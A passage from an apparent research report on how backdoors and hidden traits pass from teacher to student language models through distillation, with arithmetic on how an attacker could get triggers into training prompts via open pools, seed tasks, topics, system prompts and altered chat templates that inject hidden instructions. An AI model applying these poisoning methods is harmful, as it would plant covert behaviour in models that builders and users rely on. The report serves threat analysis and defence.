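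Researchers have since proposed several explanations:

- **Entangled tokens.** Making one token more likely can also make certain unrelated tokens more likely. A preference for owls might therefore raise the probability of particular numbers, and training on those numbers might raise the probability of "owl".
- **Divergence tokens.** Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still passed after they removed the entangled tokens. They attribute it to a few positions in the text at which teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. When they excluded these positions from the student's training, most of the effect disappeared.
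- **A steering vector.** *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the trait as a direction in the model's internal activity. The teacher's instructions have about the same effect as adding a fixed vector to that activity, and the student learns a similar vector from the text.

The last two explanations can both be true, since one concerns where in the text the signal lies and the other concerns what the student learns from it. A shared vector would also help explain why the teacher and student need a common base model, because the same direction may mean something different in another model.

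Mansurov and colleagues argue that both explanations also predict their own results. A general trait changes the teacher's probabilities at many positions in all kinds of text, so even lists of numbers contain traces of it. A narrow backdoor leaves the probabilities almost unchanged when the trigger is absent, so the data contains few traces of it for a student to learn from.

The student may not learn the exact trait either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports tests of preferences for 30 colors. The preference often spread to similar colors, and the effects became more specific with more training. Similarly, when Haselhorst and colleagues planted backdoors directly, the model learned the payload first and its limits later. If subliminal learning passes on only a faint signal, the student might learn the general payload but never the condition.

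### An owl backdoor without its trigger

Two researchers tested this in a small experiment posted on a forum. They trained a Llama 3.1 teacher to talk about owls only when a prompt began with a certain fruit. They then collected its answers to ordinary prompts without the fruit, removed every row that mentioned owls, the fruit or related words such as "nocturnal", and trained new copies of Llama 3.1 on the rest.

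When asked for their favorite animal, these students named the owl more often than students of a clean teacher did. Including the trigger didn't increase the effect and seemed to reduce it. The researchers concluded that the backdoor had turned into a weak always-on preference. They suggest that a builder could detect backdoors without knowing the trigger, by training a student on a suspect teacher's answers and looking for unusual behavior.

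The experiment is too limited to establish this. The researchers tested only four students of the backdoored teacher and two of a clean one, using a single question about animals. They asked it once without any added word, once with the trigger and eight times with other words or strings in place of the trigger. The rate of owl answers varied widely between these versions. When the added word was a different fruit, owls almost disappeared from the answers, although that word should have had no special meaning.

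The backdoored teacher also had a mild preference for owls without the trigger. The filter removed 3% to 5% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% of the clean teacher's, and several of the removed answers openly discussed owls. The backdoored teacher's students may have learned this preference independently of the trigger, either through ordinary subliminal learning or from references to owls that the filter missed.

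Mansurov and colleagues' students are a useful comparison, since some also started from the same model as their teacher and learned only from text. None of the students trained on text refused more than 2.5% of prompts without the trigger, so the backdoor didn't make them refuse generally. But a slight increase in the probability of refusing an easy question would usually have no visible effect, while a similar change can alter which favorite animal a model names, because that question has many acceptable answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also mentions earlier work in which backdoors passed by subliminal learning, so the owl result may not be the only one.

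### When the student writes the answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to each prompt, and the teacher provides its probabilities for every token along the way. The teacher writes nothing. At one position, the loss is usually the sum, over every token v, of:

q(v) × (log q(v) − log p(v))

Here p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. They are swapped relative to the usual logit distillation loss, so tokens to which the student assigns high probability count most. We might expect this to protect a clean student, because it almost never generates the payload and so gets little feedback on it.

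On-policy distillation seems to be an especially effective way to pass on a backdoor. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on the same pair of Llama 3.2 models. The backdoor's payload was compliance with harmful requests, and 2% of the prompts, about 190 of 9,600, contained the trigger.

| Method | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
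|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 15.8% | 89.2% |
| Teacher's text | 6.7% | 56.7% |
| Teacher's probabilities, usual loss | 8.3% | 61.7% |
| Teacher's probabilities, reversed loss | 16.7% | 53.3% |

The rates are consistent with a test of only 40 requests in each of three runs, so the differences among the last three rows are too small to interpret. In Mansurov and colleagues' results for the common-word trigger, with the same Dolly prompts, text gave an average of 1.1% and probabilities gave 57.5%. By contrast, text was almost as effective as probabilities when the pool contained about 190 triggered prompts. Probabilities therefore seem to have an advantage mainly because they carry information about the backdoor even when the trigger is absent, although the two experiments used different models and payloads.

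Fu and colleagues also tested whether the teacher's probabilities carry the backdoor. They paired each triggered prompt with a version that had an ordinary word in place of the trigger, averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the two, and trained the student on the average in both cases. This removed the difference that the trigger made, and the student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. Without the averaging, the backdoor passed even when they discarded every harmful answer the student wrote, so the student didn't need to produce the payload during training to learn it.

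In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used as few as 10 triggered prompts alongside 1,000 clean ones. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student with a teacher of the same size complied with about 2% of triggered requests after eight passes through the data and about 67% after sixteen. The same training made the student safer on requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown only an improvement.

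The student also learned the backdoor faster when it saw more of the teacher's probabilities. After twelve passes with the 10 triggered prompts, a student that received probabilities for 16 tokens at each position complied with 44.7% of triggered requests. A student that received only the probability of the token it had written complied with 1.9%. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) examines the same problem in models that process images as well as text, and its results suggest that a student's low initial probability of writing the payload only delays the transfer.

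These results show that on-policy distillation can pass on a backdoor even when very few prompts contain the trigger, and that a student that looks clean early in training may show the backdoor later. Every pool had at least a few triggered prompts, so the results don't show that a backdoor can pass when no prompt contains the trigger.

### Which differences matter most

Mansurov and colleagues distinguish general traits from narrow backdoors, which would explain most of these results. When no prompt contains the full trigger, the teacher's response to parts of it might still show, but only in the probabilities. A backdoor with many false triggers falls between a general trait and a narrow backdoor, which may be why the owl teacher passed on a preference but not the condition attached to it.

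A backdoor seems to pass more easily when the teacher and student share a starting model, but this isn't always necessary. In Mansurov and colleagues' tests with Dolly prompts and probabilities, students that started from the same model as their teacher refused 41.3% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 20.8% for the smaller students. Luo and colleagues found a larger gap with 3% triggered prompts. Their 3-billion-parameter student complied with 66.1% of triggered requests, while a 1.5-billion-parameter student of the same teacher complied with 0.8%. But at 10%, the smaller student reached 98.4%. In both studies, the students that didn't share a starting model were also smaller, which may explain part of the gap. De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from another company, through probabilities alone or with some help from visible French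 answers.

For text, the requirement that teacher and student share a base model may be less strict than the owl experiments suggest. The smallest Qwen student improved on ARC-Challenge after training on number lists from a larger Qwen model. The two models come from the same family and may have learned from similar data, which could make them similar enough for traces in the lists to affect the student. This is weak evidence against the requirement because it comes from one student in a single run.

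A model fine-tuned on a downloaded text dataset is unlikely to pick up a precise backdoor if no prompt contained the trigger or part of it, especially if the student and teacher come from different model families. General traits are more likely to transfer when both started from the same open model, and backdoors are more likely to transfer when the dataset's builder also publishes the teacher's output probabilities. No one seems to have run the most direct test for text, which would train a student from the same starting model as the teacher on several hundred thousand rows without the trigger, repeat the training several times, and test separately with the correct trigger, similar strings, and no trigger.

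## What an attacker gains by influencing the prompts

With text distillation, a precise backdoor is unlikely to reach a student if none of the prompts contain its trigger. An attacker who can influence the prompts can get the trigger into some of them, which raises the exposure rate q. The size of the increase depends on which part of the process the attacker can reach.

The examples below use the same rates as before. The teacher shows the payload on 90% of prompts with the trigger, and 80% of the affected rows survive cleaning, so each prompt with the trigger adds an average of 0.72 affected rows to the cleaned data.

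### Knowing the prompts in advance

An attacker with no influence over the prompts or knowledge of them gets whatever exposure rate the pool already has. For the planted subjects that Liang and colleagues counted, this was at most 0.24%.

An attacker who knows the prompt pool can choose a trigger that is common in it. In the pool of 939,343 queries, one planted subject was more than twice as common as another. An attacker who had counted first could have picked the more common subject or looked for an even more common one. The builder would find nothing wrong with the prompts, because nobody has altered them.

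De Muri and colleagues found that knowing the prompts in advance helps an attacker when students learn from the teacher's probabilities. With prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, a student complied with 7.8% of triggered requests when the attacker had planned only for the Alpaca dataset and 37.7% when the attacker had planned for both datasets.

Guessing how the builder's software works can be even more effective. The backdoored model in *SilentCall* makes a hidden tool call when the system message gives the year as 2026. Each poisoned training example is paired with a clean one whose prompt differs only in the year. If a builder's software writes the date into every system message, every prompt sent in 2026 contains the trigger. This payload could appear only when a prompt leads to a tool call, but about 11% of the examples in the Olmo 3 mix involve tool use.

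### Adding prompts to an open pool

Some builders take prompts from places where anyone can write, such as chat logs. Suppose a pool has N prompts, a share q₀ of which contain the trigger, and an attacker adds n more that all contain it. The exposure rate then rises by:

(q₀·N + n) / (N + n) − q₀ = n·(1 − q₀) / (N + n) ≈ n/N

The approximation holds when n is much smaller than N and the trigger is rare. If the attacker adds 1,000 prompts to a pool of one million, q rises by about 0.1 percentage points and the dataset gains about 720 affected rows. In a pool of nine million, q rises by only about 0.01 points, but the dataset still gains about 720 affected rows. A larger pool therefore offers little protection if the student responds mainly to the number of affected rows, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest. In their German experiment, GPT-3.5 needed at most 90 poisoned rows, and about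 125 added prompts would produce that many.

The builder's processing can reduce these numbers. If the 1,000 added prompts are near-copies and the builder keeps only one, q rises by one in a million. If the builder uses a random tenth of the pool, about 100 of the added prompts remain, so the expected number of affected rows falls from 720 to 72, while the exposure rate stays the same.

Each added prompt can look harmless by itself. A builder might still notice that many prompts with the same unusual feature came from one account or arrived in the same week, but a published prompt collection may not include the account or date for each prompt.

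### What tampering with other public data shows

Researchers have studied this kind of tampering mainly in image datasets and web text. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that it can be cheap. Many large image datasets contain captions and web addresses but not the images themselves. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and change the images that later users download. The team could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60, and between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets for $1,000. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this scale.

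An attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions, though they can choose domains whose existing captions suit their purpose. An attacker who adds prompts doesn't control the answers either, and can't select them in advance because the teacher hasn't written them yet. This attacker therefore has to predict or control the teacher.

Most instruction datasets contain the text of their prompts, so an attacker couldn't change them by buying a domain. A second weakness is more relevant to builders who make prompts from documents, for example by asking for summaries of Wikipedia articles. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's official snapshots record articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit just before an article is recorded stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later.

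Six of the ten image datasets now support integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. A similar check on a prompt collection would reveal changes made after publication, but not harmful prompts that were already there.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in pretraining data. They multiplied three probabilities:

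P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

The values were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which gives about 0.13% of the pages in a web crawl. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a large open collection of pretraining text. The team inserted the comments into saved pages to avoid harming real websites. Advertisements didn't work, because their content never appears in the extracted text.

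These figures don't apply directly to prompt pools, which have different sources and filters. But a builder could use the same formula by estimating how many prompts an outsider could submit, how many of those the builder would collect and how many would pass the filters.

### Supplying a seed task

A seed task affects the pool only through the prompts that a model writes after seeing it. Alpaca's script needs at least about 3,060 requests to generate 52,000 tasks. Each request includes three of the 175 seeds, so one seed appears in about 52 requests, which produce about 890 tasks.

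The number of tasks that contain the trigger is then 890·c, where the copying rate c is the share of the 890 tasks in which the model repeats the trigger. The copying rate is unknown, so the table shows three possible values. For one million prompts, the same method gives about 17,100 tasks from requests that include the seed.

| Copying rate (c) | Triggered prompts in 52,000 | Affected rows | Triggered prompts in one million | Affected rows |
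|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 17 | 12 |
| 1% | 9 | 6 | 171 | 123 |
| 10% | 89 | 64 | 1,714 | 1,234 |

Self-Instruct would double these numbers, because it shows six seeds per request, and its reuse of model-written tasks as examples could raise them further.

The copying rate should depend heavily on the kind of trigger. A model that writes new tasks tends to imitate the subjects and types of task in its examples, not their exact wording. It is therefore unlikely to repeat a meaningless string, which looks like a typing error. But if the trigger is a company's name, the model may well write another task about that company, and the name will usually remain even if someone later rewords the task.

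Graf and colleagues found a similar difference when a model rewrote web text that contained planted material. The rewriting removed the effect of unnatural strings but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. They studied pretraining text, so the exact share may not hold for seed tasks.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of how an attacker's examples multiply. A model turned each submitted example into about three training rows for a safety classifier, so the rows generated from 18 tampered examples could make up as much as 1% of 6,000 rows.

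A builder can read 175 seeds in an hour or two, or compare them with the public original in seconds. Someone reading the list would notice a strange string but not a task about a well-known company, since the original seeds already include one about Tesla.

### Supplying a topic or persona

A topic doesn't have to be copied, because the builder asks for prompts about it directly. If a dataset has one million rows split equally among 1,000 topics, an attacker who supplies one topic gets 1,000 rows (q = 0.1%), of which about 720 are affected. A seed would need a copying rate of almost 6% to produce as many.

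The estimate of 720 affected rows assumes that every prompt on the topic activates the backdoor. If only a tenth of them do, the number falls to 72. A narrow topic may also produce many near-duplicate prompts. If the builder removes them and only 300 of the 1,000 prompts remain, about 216 affected rows are left.

Supplying a persona is less reliable. Suppose a builder draws 500 personas at random from a list of 100,000 and writes 2,000 prompts for each. A persona the attacker added to the list would have a 0.5% chance of being drawn, so the attacker would usually get no prompts but occasionally get 2,000.

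These results come from arithmetic, not experiments. The builder could see the added entry in either list, but a list of 1,000 topics is much easier to read through than one of 100,000 personas. Even a careful reader would have little reason to question a topic such as a bank or a politician.

### Controlling the text that many prompts share

An attacker who controls how instructions are rewritten can affect a large part of the pool. If the attacker controlled one of WizardLM's six operations and the trigger stayed in the prompt during later rounds, about 24% of the pool would contain it. If the attacker controlled all six, the share would be about 80%, because the rest is the original instructions. A builder could find a fixed trigger phrase by counting the most common phrases in the finished prompts. A trigger based on a subject would be harder to find because its wording can vary.

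An attacker who controls the system prompt raises q to 100%, so the backdoor acts as an always-on bias. A builder would then notice most payloads after reading only a few rows, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden may prefer to control only the prompts on one topic.

High exposure can also prevent the student from learning the condition. If the published rows leave out the system prompt that contains the trigger, the student trains on the payload without the trigger and may learn it as a general behavior.

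### Templates that carry hidden instructions

A chat template marks where each message begins and ends, but it is often also a small program that can check the user's message and add text to it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates that come with open models and left the weights unchanged. When a user's message contained a certain ordinary phrase, the template added a hidden instruction to the system prompt.

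In one test, the instruction told the model to give plausible but false answers to factual questions. Across 18 models, average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% when the phrase was used with the altered template. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The false answers were fluent, so a filter that checks only form would keep them. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

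Fogel and colleagues didn't use these models to build a dataset, but the accuracy figures allow an estimate. If 500 of a million prompts were factual questions containing the phrase, an unaltered model would answer about 52 of them wrongly, and a model with the altered template about 426. The template checks for the whole phrase, so partial matches would not activate the backdoor. This makes it more precise than most backdoors that researchers have trained into a model's weights.

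An altered template could add the trigger for a backdoor in the weights, raising q to 100% or to any smaller share the attacker chose. It could instead supply the payload as an instruction, as in these experiments, so the attacker wouldn't need to change the weights.

The attack is hard to notice in the finished rows because a dataset normally includes the user's question and the answer but not the text the template added. A builder could run the same prompts with and without that text, but would miss the attack if none of the test prompts contained the phrase. Comparing the template with the one from the model's original developer is a better check. Fogel and colleagues recommend it but warn that it also flags harmless changes, since many organizations adapt templates to their own needs.

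Builders who use compressed models have particular reason to be careful, because the original developers usually release full-size models and other people make many of the smaller versions. In April 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a common format for compressed models that includes the template. When the team uploaded altered models there, the platform's security scans found no problems. Those scans look for malware and unsafe files, but an altered template contains only ordinary template code.

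The next table compares the kinds of influence for a pool of about one million prompts. The counts are for prompts that contain the trigger, before any cleaning.

| Influence | Triggered prompts | What the builder could see | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to about 2,400 for the subjects counted | No sign of tampering | Counts of real queries |
| Knowing the pool | Depends on the trigger, up to all prompts if the software adds it | No sign of tampering | Experiments with probabilities, reasoning for text |
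| Adding 1,000 prompts | About 1,000 more, or one more if they are near-copies | Many prompts with the same source or feature | Studies of images and web text, reasoning for prompts |
| One of 175 seeds | About 17,100 times the copying rate | One task in a short list | Mostly reasoning |
| One of 1,000 topics | 1,000 | One entry in the list | Arithmetic |
| One of 100,000 personas | Usually none, occasionally 2,000 | One entry in a long list | Arithmetic |
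| One of six rewriting operations | Up to about 240,000 | A repeated phrase or subject | Reasoning |
| System prompt | All | The system prompt, and the payload in most rows | Reasoning |
| Chat template | Any number up to all | Differences from the original template | Experiments on models, but not on datasets |

### Why an attacker would also need the teacher

An attacker who can add complete rows to a dataset doesn't need a backdoored teacher, because those rows can already contain the payload. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes experiments in which an ordinary model wrote the poisoned answers in advance, at a cost the paper calls negligible compared with training.

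Planting answers works only if the builder keeps them. The Olmo 3 developers replaced many older answers with new ones, which would delete a planted answer but keep its prompt. If a clean teacher writes the new answers, the attacker gains nothing from the trigger in those prompts. Training on those prompts with clean answers would even weaken a backdoor that enters through other data, as in Yan and colleagues' tests.

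Prompts alone can sometimes make a clean model produce the payload. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied users who can write prompts and vote on the model's answers but can't edit those answers. In simulated logs, the attacker's prompts led an unaltered model to state a falsehood some of the time, and the attacker then voted for those answers. After training on the votes, models repeated invented facts and wrote insecure code in other contexts. They report that a few hundred such interactions were enough. This attack depends on the developer training on user votes, which an ordinary instruction dataset doesn't include.

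In *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*, Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) found another exception, in image classifiers. They made tiny changes to images that caused a clean teacher to mislabel them. They also added a visible mark to the images as the trigger. Students trained on the teacher's outputs for these images learned to connect the mark with the wrong label. Text has no exact counterpart to a tiny pixel change, and strange wording that misleads a language model is easier to notice.

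The input has to cause the bad answer both in Hillel and colleagues' work and with a backdoored teacher. Hillel and colleagues' prompts contained the false claim, so a careful reader could have found it. With a backdoored teacher, the prompt needs only the trigger, which can be an ordinary name or phrase.

When an attacker combines a backdoored teacher with influence over the prompts, each part looks harmless on its own. The prompts look like normal questions, and the teacher answers normally when tested without the trigger. The payload appears in answers that the builder generated, so the records show a known model and date, and no outsider appears to have written that text.

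The finished rows still contain the payload. If an attacker added 1,000 prompts to the pool of one million, the 720 affected rows would make up about 0.09% of the cleaned dataset. A reader would need to check about 3,300 random rows for a 95% chance of seeing one. After finding one, the builder could search for similar prompts and might find the rest.

The attacker also needs the same builder to choose their model and collect their prompts. Suppose a builder has a 1% chance of choosing the model and a 20% chance of collecting the prompts. If the two are independent, both happen 0.2% of the time. An attacker who planted complete rows, with prompts and answers, would succeed 20% of the time if the builder kept the answers.

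If the trigger is common, adding prompts may not be worth the effort. Liang and colleagues' pool already contains 845 to 2,254 related queries, from which a backdoored teacher alone would produce about 610 to 1,620 affected rows. Another 1,000 prompts would at most roughly double that number.

Adding prompts helps an attacker most when the trigger is rare. Testers and later users are unlikely to activate a rare trigger by accident, but the ordinary prompts used to generate training data seldom contain it either. Fu and colleagues found that student models learned a backdoor from a backdoored teacher's text when about 2% of the prompts contained the trigger.

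An attacker who poisons pretraining data doesn't need a teacher, but later training may remove much of the effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on text in which 0.1% was poisoned to favor one company over another. In their largest model, the preference for the favored company rose by 19 percentage points, but the difference fell to less than three points after instruction training on clean data. A teacher's answers enter during instruction training itself, so there is less later training that could weaken their effect.

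An attack that needs both a backdoored teacher and influence over the prompts becomes much easier if one download supplies both. A model file with an altered template can provide the backdoored teacher and part of every prompt, so the attacker has to succeed only once. The same applies if a builder takes the teacher and a recommended prompt collection from one untrusted publisher. Getting the weights, template and prompts from separate original sources would make the combined attack harder, even if the builder couldn't detect a backdoor in any of them.
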